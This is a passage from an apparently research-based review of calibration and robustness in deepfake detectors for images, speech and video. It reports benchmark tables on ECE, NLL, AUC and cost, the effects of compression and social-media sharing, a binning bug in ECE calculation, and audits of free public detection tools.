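Guillaro and colleagues calculate ECE by comparing scores with the share of fakes, weighted as if half the images were fake. They also report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average cross-entropy penalty, with the same weighting. A detector that always answered 0.5 would have an NLL of 0.69, and confident errors can raise the NLL without limit.

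The version of *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* presented at the CVPR conference in 2025 compares two copies of the same network. One learned from B-Free's images and the other from D3, a public collection of about 8 million fakes from four generators:

| Generator | D3: AUC | D3: ECE | D3: NLL | B-Free: AUC | B-Free: ECE | B-Free: NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
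| SDXL | 1.000 | 0.016 | 0.03 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.999 | 0.048 | 0.11 | 0.993 | 0.044 | 0.14 |
| DALL·E 3 | 1.000 | 0.120 | 0.22 | 0.996 | 0.037 | 0.10 |
| Firefly | 1.000 | 0.138 | 0.22 | 1.000 | 0.011 | 0.02 |
| DALL·E 2 | 1.000 | 0.146 | 0.27 | 0.997 | 0.044 | 0.12 |
| Midjourney | 0.998 | 0.156 | 0.33 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| FLUX | 0.988 | 0.350 | 1.07 | 0.979 | 0.149 | 0.40 |

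The network trained on D3 ranked images from all seven generators almost perfectly, but its scores were well calibrated only for SDXL, the only one of the seven in D3, and the related Stable Diffusion 3.5. On FLUX, its ECE was 0.350 and its balanced accuracy was only 63%. Biswas found that calibration error rose almost in step with falling AUC, but that study had no results for unfamiliar generators with AUC above 0.83. The FLUX result fills that gap, showing that a detector can rank images almost perfectly and still give poorly calibrated scores.

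Because the ranking was so good, recalibration with labelled examples could remove much of this error. Better training data also removed much of it, without any examples from FLUX. In the 2024 preprint, which used a different network, adding the copies with replaced objects barely changed the average AUC (from 0.944 to 0.954) but cut the average ECE from 0.149 to 0.066, and the ECE on FLUX from 0.404 to 0.065. Guillaro and colleagues still expect the approach to fail on generators that work completely differently from Stable Diffusion.

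Neither version of the paper gives ECE for every detector on every generator. The conference version gives it by detector for FakeInversion, a collection that pairs images from 13 generators with similar real images from the web. The preprint gives NLL for each detector and generator. The table combines the two for ten detectors, with the conference figures for B-Free throughout:

| Detector | FakeInversion: AUC | FakeInversion: ECE | FakeInversion: NLL | Midjourney: NLL | DALL·E 3: NLL | FLUX: NLL | Stable Diffusion 3.5: NLL |
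|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNDetect | 0.543 | 0.488 | 7.94 | 8.45 | 12.9 | 10.1 | 5.30 |
| UnivFD | 0.549 | 0.391 | 2.19 | 2.35 | 3.94 | 3.45 | 1.07 |
| RINE | 0.696 | 0.319 | 4.84 | 5.03 | 20.5 | 10.1 | 1.22 |
| DeFake | 0.698 | 0.225 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| C2P-CLIP | 0.741 | 0.260 | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.73 | 1.30 | 0.93 |
| AIDE | 0.855 | 0.137 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 1.38 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
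| CoDE | 0.875 | 0.143 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.97 | 1.27 |
| NPR | 0.916 | 0.123 | 4.96 | 16.6 | 29.9 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| DMID | 0.973 | 0.041 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 7.08 | 1.27 | 0.01 |
| B-Free | 0.993 | 0.144 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

Across all 15 detectors for which the paper gives ECE on FakeInversion, the correlation between AUC and ECE works out to −0.94, close to what Biswas found across generators. A low AUC is therefore a fair reason to reject a detector, but AUC is a poor guide for choosing among good ones. B-Free had a higher AUC than DMID but more than three times the ECE.

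NPR's results show why the paper reports two measures. Its moderate-looking ECE of 0.123 is close to the 0.13 it would have if it were always completely certain, since 13% of its verdicts are wrong. If its correct verdicts added almost nothing to its log loss, each wrong one added about 38 on average, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of less than one in 10 quadrillion.

DMID's errors were harder to predict. Its penalty was almost zero on Midjourney and on Stable Diffusion 3.5, the newest generator in the table, but 7.08 on the older DALL·E 3. The real photographs came from the same collection as in the Midjourney test, so nearly all of this penalty must come from the fakes. Fakes carry half the weight, so their average penalty was about 14. That is equivalent to giving a fake image less than a one-in-a-million probability of being fake, which would leave a user no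 reason to check it further.

The generator only partly explains these differences. Guillaro and colleagues found that RINE's scores for DALL·E 3 images could fall on the "real" or "fake" side depending on which collection the images came from. They attribute this to detectors learning clues such as file format and subject matter from their training sets.

### A threshold fixed in advance

The speech competition measured calibration by its effect on decisions. Higher scores meant genuine speech, and the organisers encouraged teams to submit the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The main measure was a cost:

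cost = 1.9 × share of genuine speech rejected + share of fakes accepted

The factor of 1.9 is (0.95 × 1) / (0.05 × 10), which assumes that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording. If the scores are correct log-likelihood ratios, accepting recordings that score above −ln 1.9, or −0.64, minimises the expected cost. The organisers calculated the "actual" cost at this threshold and a "minimum" cost at the threshold that worked best on the test data. They also reported the log-likelihood-ratio cost that Dimitri and colleagues used for images, which is 1 for a detector whose scores provide no evidence.

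Four of the 34 entries that were free to use outside training data show how far these measures can diverge:

| Rank | Equal error rate | Minimum cost | Actual cost | Likelihood-ratio cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.59% | 0.075 | 1.000 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 3.41% | 0.094 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 3.42% | 0.094 | 0.138 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 5.77% | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.24 |

A system that accepts every recording has an actual cost of 1.000, and 14 of the 34 entries had exactly that cost. Wang and colleagues explain that the top teams had scaled their scores to lie between 0 and 1. All such scores exceed the competition's fixed threshold of −0.64, so these systems accepted every fake. At that threshold, the winning detector would have been far less useful than the one ranked twelfth.

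This gap comes mostly from the scale of the scores. A perfect detector that gave 1 to all genuine speech and 0 to all fakes would still have a likelihood-ratio cost of 0.73, not far below the winner's 0.79, if those scores were treated as log-likelihood ratios. The teams had little reason to convert their scores, because the ranking depended only on the minimum cost. The competition therefore shows that developers neglected calibration, but not how much the new attacks harmed it.

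*WeDefense* (2026), which describes a toolkit for detecting fake audio, comes closer to isolating that harm. Its developers converted two detectors' outputs into log-likelihood ratios, fitted a logistic recalibration rule on the competition's development data and applied it unchanged to the evaluation data. For the better detector, recalibration reduced the likelihood-ratio cost on the evaluation data from 1.28, which is worse than no evidence, to 0.56, compared with 0.08 on the development data after recalibration. For the weaker detector, the cost on the evaluation data fell from 5.92 to 0.91, so even the recalibrated scores carried almost no information.

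A frozen calibrator helped with unfamiliar attacks, but much of the loss remained. Some of the remaining loss comes from weaker ranking, which rescaling the scores cannot fix. The evaluation recordings also differ from the development recordings in speakers and compression, and the low development loss was measured on the same data that the developers used for fitting.

Recent detectors do much better on this test. A company's paper, *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), reports a minimum cost of 0.004, an actual cost of 0.006 and a likelihood-ratio cost of 0.015. The test's attacks were two years old by then, so these results don't show how the model would score speech from a new generator.

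In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested whether a threshold set on one collection worked on another. Their detector had an equal error rate of 0.21% on the 2019 edition of the competition and 11.2% on In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake speech recorded under other conditions. When they kept the 2019 threshold, the detector accepted only 0.3% of the fakes in In-the-Wild but rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech. The equal error rate did not reflect this failure because it is calculated at a threshold chosen afterwards from the new collection's labels.

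Those rejections don't prove that the scores were wrong as probabilities. The 2019 threshold was a logit of 4.97, which corresponds to a 0.7% probability of a fake. A recording with a 1% probability of being fake would have been rejected, even though someone reading the score would have judged it almost certainly genuine. Zhou and Wang did not report calibration error, which would show whether the scores were wrong.

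### What accuracy and AUC leave open

Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of images, audio and video that had circulated online, led many researchers to conclude that older test sets no longer resembled the fakes people encounter. But Shykula and colleagues point out that collections like this often don't record which generator made each item. When they don't, a detector's failure could come from the generator, the compression or the subject of the picture.

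Ren and colleagues name the generators, and they used the detectors as published, without retraining them or adjusting their thresholds. The best detector averaged 75.0% accuracy over the 12 collections and the worst averaged 37.5%. On images from FLUX Dev, Firefly 4 and Midjourney 7, average accuracy was between 18% and 30%. The detectors' ranking also changed greatly between collections. Rank correlations between pairs of collections ranged from 0.01 to 0.87, and the best detector on one collection could fall nearly 20 places on another.

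These results show that detectors' verdicts at the usual threshold are unreliable on many generators. But accuracy counts a fake scored 0.45 and a fake scored 0.01 as the same error, even though the first score indicates uncertainty and the second indicates near certainty that the image is real. Accuracy also doesn't show whether a different threshold would have separated real images from fakes, as one did for GLIDE's fakes in the study by Yang and colleagues.

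An AUC clearly below 0.5 proves that a detector is miscalibrated, whatever the base rate. If scores are calibrated, the share of fakes rises with the score, so fakes must on the whole score at least as high as real items, which keeps the AUC at 0.5 or above.

Shykula and colleagues tested nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset, on ten sets of videos from seven generators. AUC was below 0.5 in 34 of the 90 pairings and below 0.4 in 18, which is too low to be explained by chance. The detector Effort had an AUC of 0.136 on Grok Imagine, so it usually scored Grok's fakes as less suspicious than real videos. The best detector, GenD-PE, averaged 0.727. Recalibration might correct its scores, but AUC doesn't measure how large their errors were beforehand.

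Much of the failure came from old training data. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on clips from one recent generator, HunyuanVideo, and its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.968 on Grok Imagine and from 0.766 to 0.956 on Veo 3.1, but stayed at about 0.70 on Kling 3.0. Retraining instead on clips from LTX 2.3 lowered the average AUC over all generators from 0.760 to 0.723, so recent training data helps only if it resembles the next generator's output.

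How convincing a video looks to people does not show whether a detector can assess it. When LTX 2.3 animated the first frame of a real video, people called 25% of the results fake, about the same as the 24% of real videos they called fake. Three of the detectors had AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 on the same videos.

### Scores that shift between datasets

Researchers usually calculate AUC separately for each dataset and average the results. The average can hide a shift in scores from one dataset to another. Suppose a detector gives these scores:

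| Dataset | Real items | Fakes | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| A and B mixed equally | 0.1 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.75 |

The average AUC is 1.00, but when the two datasets are mixed, fakes from A score lower than real items from B. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector labels everything from A real and everything from B fake, so half its classifications are wrong. A single recalibration rule can't correct the scores for both datasets, because it would have to preserve their order.

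*Rethinking Cross-Domain Evaluation for Face Forgery Detection* (Luo, Chen and Liu, 2026) looks for shifts in detectors' scores between datasets by comparing real faces from one dataset with fakes from another. Cross-AUC is the average AUC over all such pairs. A detector called Forensics Adapter had AUCs of 0.914 and 0.890 within two of the datasets. Its AUC was 0.980 when one dataset's real faces were paired with the other's fakes, and 0.665 for the opposite pairing. One would expect this difference if scores were generally higher in one dataset than in the other.

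Luo and colleagues report substantial drops under their measure, but for nine of the ten detectors its average was within about 0.01 of the ordinary within-dataset average, because gains in one direction offset losses in the other. The lowest score for any pair is more informative. Xception averaged 0.774 under their measure and 0.775 within datasets, but its lowest pair scored 0.623.

*When AUC Misleads* (Nguyen, Radoi and colleagues, 2026) proposed a different measure two months later, also called Cross-AUC. It combines the average AUC with "polarization", the Wasserstein distance between the scores of real items and those of fakes. This distance is the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If real items score near 0 and fakes near 1 in every dataset, polarization is close to 1 and the scores have little room to shift. In the example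 above, polarization is only 0.3. On seven benchmarks, Nguyen and colleagues found that their measure matched performance on the combined data better than the average AUC did.

However, polarization is an indirect sign of shift. A detector that gave 0.3 to all real items and 0.6 to all fakes in every dataset would also have a polarization of 0.3, even though its scores would not shift. Better calibration can also lower polarization. In the first worked example, replacing scores of 0.9 and 0.1 with 0.7 and 0.3 removed the calibration error. The same change halves polarization from 0.32 to 0.16, so the calibrated detector would score lower on Cross-AUC.

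### An ECE of 0.27 for a nearly perfect forecast

A benchmark that reports ECE can still miscalculate it. Biswas found a fault in a common method, which sorts the items by score and cuts the list into groups of equal size. Many sorting programs leave items with the same score in their original file order. If the file lists all the real items first, the groups then separate real items from fakes that have the same score.

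In one of Biswas's tests, a recalibrated detector gave every item a score of 0.838, and 83.0% of the items were fake. The correct ECE is the difference between the two, 0.008. After the faulty sort, about 17% of the groups contained only real items, each with a gap of 0.838 between the score and the share of fakes. The other 83% contained only fakes, with a gap of 0.162:

ECE = 0.17 × 0.838 + 0.83 × 0.162 = 0.277

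The program returned 0.268, slightly less because one of the 15 groups contained both kinds. If p is both the constant score and the share of fakes, the general formula is:

ECE = (1 − p) × p + p × (1 − p) = 2p(1 − p)

With equal numbers of real items and fakes, the fault would give a perfectly calibrated forecast an ECE of 0.5.

The fault affects weak detectors most. When a detector's scores barely distinguish fake items from real ones, isotonic regression pools most of the scores into one value, which creates the ties that cause the error. A good detector keeps many different values and has fewer large ties. In Biswas's earlier analysis of Xception, recalibrated with labels from each generator, the fault produced a correlation of −0.86 between AUC and ECE. With the corrected calculation, the correlation was 0.01.

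The correction overturned the earlier conclusion that recalibration fails for weak detectors even with labels. It also overturned Biswas's finding that recalibrated scores were less reliable for some demographic groups than for others. After the correction, no difference between groups was statistically significant, but the data included only 70 people, so small differences could remain undetected. The correction did not affect the link between AUC and the error of the raw scores, because raw scores rarely tie.

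Biswas fixes the fault by adding a tiny random number to each score before sorting, which spreads tied items evenly over the groups. Grouping by fixed ranges of scores also avoids it, because equal scores always fall in the same range. Biswas now tests the program with a constant forecast on a file sorted by label. The ECE in this test should be close to the difference between the forecast and the share of fakes.

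## What compression and deliberate edits do to the scores

The benchmarks described so far mostly vary the generator. In practice, detectors also score both real and fake files that platforms, phones and users have altered.

### Traces that handling removes or adds

Many image detectors look for faint regularities in an image's finest texture, and JPEG compression saves space partly by discarding that texture. Heavy compression also adds its own pattern of edges around blocks of eight by eight pixels. *FAIR* (2026) describes a training method that raised the accuracy of a detector called PatchCraft by about 19 points under very light compression but lowered it under heavy compression. The paper attributes the drop to the block pattern.

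Each platform processes images differently. For *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) sent 60,000 images through Facebook, X and Telegram. Facebook recompressed them at JPEG qualities between 61 and 92 and shrank any image wider than 720 pixels. X used a quality of 87 and Telegram 85, with other size limits. Images of up to 768 by 768 pixels serve as a control because X left them untouched. Detection rates for fakes of that size changed by at most 0.02 on X, so the losses on other images come from the processing.

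Phone networks remove part of the sound. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a vendor's paper, describes a test that imitates older phone calls by keeping only frequencies from 300 to 3,400 hertz and then applying a codec, a program that compresses sound. As of November 2026, the organisers had published no results for it. Results with other codecs vary widely. In *Unmasking Deepfakes* (2025), one speech detector had an equal error rate of 0.59% without a codec and between 0.72% and 16.29% under eleven codec conditions. Training the detector differently lowered the highest rate to 11.03% but raised the rate without a codec to 1.44%.

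Some newer codecs rebuild speech with a neural network, as many speech generators do, so they can leave similar traces in a real recording. According to *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026), training a detector on speech rebuilt in this way teaches it to associate codec traces with fakes. The detector may then flag real speech as fake when it has only been compressed.

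### Which way the scores move

Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, subtracted each image's original score from its score after processing and averaged the differences separately for real images and fakes. If compression only destroys evidence, both groups should move towards 0.5, with real images scoring higher and fakes lower by about the same amount. If both groups move in the same direction, the detector treats compression itself as a sign of one class.

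They tested six published detectors on 1,000 photographs and on fakes from ten generators, at JPEG qualities from 100 down to 10. The table gives the average change over all quality levels:

| Detector | Real images | Fakes |
|---|---|---|
| B-Free | +0.045 | −0.093 |
| UnivFD | +0.063 | −0.073 |
| RINE | +0.149 | −0.148 |
| DRCT | +0.218 | −0.065 |
| SPAI | +0.099 | −0.222 |
| AIDE | −0.547 | −0.528 |

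Compression moved the scores of five of the six detectors towards the middle, though DRCT's error was mainly on real images and SPAI's was mainly on fakes. AIDE's scores moved towards "real" for both real and fake images. Its average score for real photographs fell by 0.547. Because scores can't go below 0, those photographs must have averaged at least 0.547 before compression, so AIDE had rated them more likely fake than real. Compression corrected that error, and AIDE's accuracy and AUC rose even though its scores now mainly measured how compressed an image was.

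DRCT's scores rose under WebP compression, and enlarging an image tended to raise the scores of UnivFD, DRCT and SPAI.

Compressing real and fake training images differently can cause this kind of bias. Ricker and colleagues trained one copy of a detector on compressed photographs and uncompressed fakes. When they compressed the test images, its scores fell by 0.49 for real images and 0.57 for fakes. In a copy trained on uncompressed photographs and compressed fakes, scores rose by 0.62 for real images and 0.25 for fakes. When they applied random compression to both classes in training, scores rose by only 0.08 for real images and fell by only 0.03 for fakes.

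A detector described in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) had learned to judge images by file format. It labelled as fake every file that had passed through its developers' own re-encoder, including real photographs. Five public detectors gave nearly the same results after the developers converted the fakes to WebP, but none had been accurate on the original files.

The same mismatch in a test set can make compression appear to help. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports a detector whose AUC rose by 0.022 under heavy JPEG compression. Half of that gain disappeared when the researchers first saved all the images at the same quality.

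These averages don't show whether individual errors had low or high confidence scores. An average fall of 0.15 could mean that every fake lost 0.15, or that 15% of the fakes dropped from 1 to 0. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), an ensemble of five detectors misclassified 106 of 2,000 images, usually with low confidence, and the misclassified images were more heavily compressed than the rest. But the type of damage matters. In Zheng and Seidman's tests, wrong verdicts on blurred images tended to be more confident than correct ones.

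### Images after sharing

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, sent 10,000 real images and 10,000 fakes through messaging and social platforms, between two and six times each. They also made copies by printing, projecting or displaying the images and then scanning or photographing the result. They tested 17 detectors, nearly all of them tuned on part of the same collection. After sharing, 14 caught fewer fakes and 12 recognised more of the real images, so scores generally moved towards "real". The table shows the percentage of verdicts that were correct for five of the detectors:

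| Detector | Fakes: original | Fakes: shared | Fakes: rephotographed or scanned | Real: original | Real: shared | Real: rephotographed or scanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5 | 92.8 | 64.3 | 95.5 | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| AIDE | 79.0 | 74.7 | 76.0 | 78.9 | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| DIRE | 89.7 | 90.3 | 1.4 | 98.3 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| Freq-Net | 76.1 | 4.5 | 37.5 | 82.2 | 98.6 | 78.0 |
| SAFE | 98.3 | 0.9 | 2.3 | 88.2 | 98.9 | 98.8 |

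In a stream with equal numbers of real and fake images, 2% of the images that SAFE called real before sharing would be fake. After sharing, the figure would be 50%, which is no better than guessing. Sharing had little effect on AIDE, although its published version had reacted more strongly to compression than any other detector in the *BIAS-ID* tests. Differences in training data between the two versions may explain this.

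Newer detectors perform better. *Simplicity Prevails* (2026) reports that a simple classifier built on MetaCLIP2, a large pretrained image network, was about 72% accurate on both the shared and the recaptured images in this collection.

People who judged a sample of the images became less accurate too, but also less sure. They felt somewhat or very certain of 51.8% of their answers on original images, 38.3% on shared ones and 22.7% on rephotographed or scanned ones.

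### Estimating whether a detector is right on a damaged image

A single recalibration rule uses only the score, so it can't distinguish an untouched image from a badly blurred one with the same score. A correction that suits real images may also be wrong for fakes. In *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026), WebP compression raised the scores of real images by about one standard deviation in two networks and hardly changed those of fakes. Subtracting this offset, measured on real images, from every score returned the real images almost to their old scores, but the fakes' scores dropped by 0.8 and 1.0 standard deviations.

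The direction of the error also varies between detectors. In *Enabling Your Forensic Detector Know How Well It Performs on Distorted Samples*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) plotted logits before and after four social platforms processed the images. One detector's logits for fakes moved towards those for real images, while another's logits for both groups moved towards the centre. A retrained version of SAFE scored real images like fakes, the opposite of what SAFE did in the sharing test above.

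Their method, DACOM, leaves the score alone and adds a second number that estimates how far to trust a given detector on a given image. To build it, they applied eight distortions at ten strengths each to images whose originals they had. For each type of distortion, they compared every damaged image with its original using a standard measure of image quality, and sorted the images into groups by the amount of damage. They then calculated the detector's balanced accuracy in each group and gave every image in the group the same label:

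label = 2 × (balanced accuracy − 0.5), or 0 if this is negative

A group on which the detector is 75% accurate gets a label of 0.5, and one on which its accuracy is no better than chance gets 0. Finally, they trained a small network to predict the label from the damaged image alone, since a user won't have the original. The network combines the detector's internal features with separate sets of features for image quality and distortion type.

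The training images came from ProGAN and matching real photographs. The researchers tested DACOM with six detectors on other images from the same source and on images from other generators, on which each detector had been at least 75% accurate before distortion. The table gives the average balanced accuracy in percent, first on all images and then after discarding the 40% that each method trusted least. In the two quality rows, it shows the best measure for each test:

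| | Same source, one distortion | Same source, 2–4 distortions | Other sources, one distortion | Other sources, 2–4 distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 84.4 | 72.8 | 70.2 | 60.6 |
| Image quality, no original needed | 89.3 | 76.1 | 73.3 | 63.1 |
| Image quality, compared with original | 92.3 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 63.9 |
| Recalibrated score | 92.2 | 76.5 | 73.7 | 61.1 |
| DACOM | 93.5 | 79.0 | 77.3 | 64.2 |

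DACOM had a lead of 1 to 4 points over the quality measures that a user could apply, and it also beat those that need the original. Its lead over the recalibrated score was small in the easiest test. In the hardest test, where both the source and the combination of distortions were unfamiliar, 36% of the remaining verdicts were still wrong.

DACOM was more useful for choosing between detectors. On familiar distortions, using the classification from the detector with the highest DACOM value for each image was 95.4% accurate, compared with 89.6% when the recalibrated scores were used to choose and 92.6% for the best single detector. On unfamiliar distortions, including those from four social platforms, the accuracies were 92.9%, 90.3% and 91.5%, respectively.

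Reading DACOM's output as a probability takes care. The researchers aim to estimate the chance that the detector is right, but their labels set guessing at 0, so an output of 0.5 stands for 75%. The labels also don't distinguish between "real" and "fake" verdicts. Suppose that under some distortion the detector recognises every real image but only half the fakes. With equal numbers of each, its "fake" verdicts are always right and its "real" verdicts are right two times in three, but DACOM's label gives both a reliability of 75%.

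### Combinations that nobody has tested

DACOM's weak results on several distortions at once are an example of a wider problem that Berisha, Kadambi and Lenz call "coverage debt" in *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize*. A recording's properties depend on the device, the room, the codec, the platform, the speaker's style, language and accent, and the tool that made the fake. The number of possible combinations is the product of the number of options for each factor. With 10 devices, 5 rooms, 8 codecs and 20 speech generators, there are 8,000 combinations, and one new codec adds another 1,000. Data collection can't keep up because it grows only additively.

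One study tested a strong detector by regrouping the results of an earlier benchmark, which had paired nine collections of real speech with more than 160 sets of fakes released between 2019 and 2024 and calculated an equal error rate for each pair. Error rates were low for fakes from 2019 and 2021 and modest for 2022, then rose sharply for 2024 in nearly every kind of speech. They were highest for meetings, interviews and social media recordings, and lowest for read speech. The detector had already been trained with added noise, echo and codec distortion.

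These results support the claim that both the generator and the recording conditions matter. They don't test the multiplication, because the kinds of speech differ in device, room, codec and style all at once. The argument also depends on a detector learning little about one combination from similar ones. Berisha and colleagues defend this assumption by saying that the traces separating real from synthetic speech are inconsistent across conditions. For images, at least, some learning does carry over. CLIP-D, a detector in the *TrueFake* tests whose training included JPEG compression, performed fairly well on platforms whose processing was not in its training.

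### Edits made to mislead a detector

Unlike compression, which damages files regardless of how a detector will score them, an adversarial edit is a change made to mislead the detector. Kose and colleagues tested such edits on the Bayesian version of ResNet18, using fakes from five manipulation methods. Accuracy fell from 90–97% to 0–3%, far below what guessing would achieve, with an average loss of 93.5 points.

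In their discussion, the researchers extend this weakness to all types of detector, but they published figures only for this one. The attack also relied on a detector of the same design, so the test provides little evidence about other designs. The researchers do not report whether the network's uncertainty rose after the attack, which would show whether abstention could have helped.

Calibration on past data gives no assurance against an attacker, who can change how common fakes are at a given score. Suppose 1,000 past items scored 0.05 and 50 of them were fake, so the detector was calibrated at that score. If an attacker then finds a kind of fake that scores 0.05 and submits 500 of them, 550 of the 1,500 items with that score are fake, or 37%.

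Average performance is misleading for the same reason. If a detector misses 1% of fakes under 99 conditions and 60% under one, it misses 1.6% on average. But an attacker who knows the weak condition will use it every time, and the detector will miss 60% of that attacker's fakes. Berisha and colleagues conclude that the worst case determines security.

### Compared with a new generator

The *TrueFake* tests allow a direct comparison of sharing with a change of generator. Dell'Anna and colleagues trained six detectors on unshared images from two generators and tested them on those two and on six others, before and after sharing. The table averages their published rates, in percent, for Facebook, the most damaging of the three platforms:

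| Detector | Known fakes caught: original | Unseen fakes caught: original | Known fakes caught: Facebook | Unseen fakes caught: Facebook | Real images flagged: original | Real images flagged: Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R50-E2P | 99.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 69.7 | 2.5 | 18.0 |
| R50-ND | 100 | 71.5 | 92.5 | 76.8 | 0 | 7.5 |
| MISLNet | 99.5 | 47.7 | 84.5 | 73.7 | 2.0 | 58.0 |
| NPR | 100 | 46.8 | 10.5 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
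| CLIP-D | 97.0 | 91.7 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 3.5 | 11.0 |
| P2G | 96.5 | 88.7 | 49.5 | 54.8 | 0.5 | 0 |

Unseen generators reduced the share of fakes caught by an average of 28 percentage points across the six detectors, and Facebook's processing reduced it by 31. Which did more harm depended on the detector. Facebook's processing nearly disabled NPR, which compares neighbouring pixels, while unseen generators did more harm to R50-ND.

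Sharing images on Facebook also raised the average proportion of real images flagged as synthetic from 2% to 16%. A new generator can't cause this error because it doesn't change real images. An operator who had used unshared photographs to set a conformal limit on false alarms therefore couldn't rely on that limit for shared ones.

Sharing the images left MISLNet's "fake" verdict with almost no value as evidence. The detector caught 74% of unseen fakes after sharing, up from 48%, but it also flagged 58% of real images, so the likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict fell from about 24 to 1.3.

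Neither sharing study reports ECE, so there is no figure for compression to set beside those that Biswas measured across generators.

In these image tests, the two harms together lowered detection by 38 points. This was less than the sum of their separate effects, partly because detectors such as MISLNet had started to label more images as fake, whether real or not. In the DACOM tests, the combined drop was roughly the sum of the two. Moving to other sources lowered balanced accuracy by 14 points under one distortion and by 12 under several.

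Compression added more percentage points to a speech detector's error rate on collections where the rate was already higher. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* reports the detector's equal error rate on three collections, before and after compression with ordinary codecs at the lowest bitrate tested. The rate rose from 0.3% to 8.0% on the 2019 competition data, from 8.3% to 25.1% on In-the-Wild, and from 11.4% to 35.8% on a third collection.

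## What audits of detectors in public use have found

Most of the detectors in the benchmarks above are research models that their developers trained once and never updated. A company that sells a detector can retrain it when a new generator appears, so its product might avoid the failures of a frozen model. Outside groups have begun to test these products by submitting files and comparing the answers with the truth.

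### Six free tools and an investigator

In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) tested six free image tools. Three (Forensically, FotoForensics and InVID & WeVerify) are forensic tools that map compression traces, noise or repeated regions for a person to interpret. The other three (DecopyAI, FaceOnLive and BitMind) are AI classifiers that return a verdict and a percentage. Two investigators with experience analysing images for law enforcement ran the tests.

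The audit tested the forensic tools on 100 images, 63 of them fake, and the classifiers on 150 others, 90 of them fake. The 90 fakes came from GANs such as StyleGAN3 and StarGAN2, diffusion models such as Midjourney 6, the face-swap tool SimSwap, and HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars. Before the classifiers were run, one investigator judged all 150 images by eye without knowing which were fake, using only zoom and taking an average of 43 seconds per image.

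| | Images | Fakes caught | Real images recognised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forensically | 100 | 83% | 70% | 78% |
| FotoForensics | 100 | 84% | 57% | 74% |
| InVID & WeVerify | 100 | 87% | 38% | 69% |
| FaceOnLive | 150 | 70% | 92% | 79% |
| BitMind | 150 | 52% | 92% | 68% |
| DecopyAI | 150 | 48% | 93% | 66% |
| Investigator | 150 | 94% | 93% | 94% |

The forensic tools caught most fakes but flagged many real photographs as suspicious. InVID & WeVerify flagged one because it showed a vivid object against a contrasting background, and Forensically flagged the repeating texture of a building as copied regions. The classifiers correctly labelled nearly all the real images but missed between 30% and 52% of the fakes.

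Some of this contrast may come from the test sets. Of the 37 real photographs given to the forensic tools, 19 had harmless edits such as cropping, which can leave the traces these tools detect. The forensic results also depend on how the investigator read the maps.

When the investigator and a classifier agreed about an image, they were right 97% of the time, and when they disagreed, the investigator was right 83% to 89% of the time. But this was only one person, whose skill may not be typical. In a later version for the forensics conference DFRWS APAC, Rettinger and colleagues describe the result more cautiously, as a higher accuracy estimate on this set of images.

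None of the classifiers caught any of the ten HeyGen images. Their other misses showed no pattern by generator age. DecopyAI caught all ten StyleGAN3 faces but only one of ten from StarGAN2. BitMind's free website caught 24 of the 40 diffusion images, although its developers report almost perfect AUC on many diffusion models. The website may run a different model from the one they tested. Image size may also matter, since FaceOnLive caught 28 of the 54 fakes no larger than 500 pixels and 35 of the 36 larger ones. Ten images per generator are too few to separate these possible causes.

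### What the free tools' percentages were worth

Rettinger and colleagues also recorded the percentages. They published the average score for correct and incorrect verdicts, and combining these averages with the error counts shows how far the scores were from the share of fakes:

| | Called real: average score | Called real: share fake | Called fake: average score | Called fake: share fake | ECE at least |
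|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecopyAI | 3% | 46% | 89% | 91% | 0.30 |
| FaceOnLive | 5% | 33% | 93% | 93% | 0.16 |
| BitMind | 24% | 44% | 85% | 90% | 0.15 |

The last column treats each verdict as one group. Smaller groups could raise the measured error but not lower it, so the true ECE on these images is at least this high. FaceOnLive was 11 points more accurate than BitMind but had about the same minimum error, because BitMind's low scores were less extreme.

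DecopyAI's high scores were accurate, and almost all the error was in its low scores. It labelled 103 images real, with an average score of about 3%, but 47 of them were fake. The ten HeyGen fakes had an average score of 0.05%, lower than the 3.1% average for the real images it labelled correctly. Someone using the scores to choose which images to recheck would have checked the HeyGen fakes last.

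Since 60% of the images were fake, the base rate could explain part of this error, but no single base rate makes the scores correct for both verdicts. If only 6% had been fake and the error rates had stayed the same, about 3% of the images that DecopyAI called real would have been fake, which matches their low scores. But only 31% of the images it called fake would have been fake, even though their scores were around 90%.

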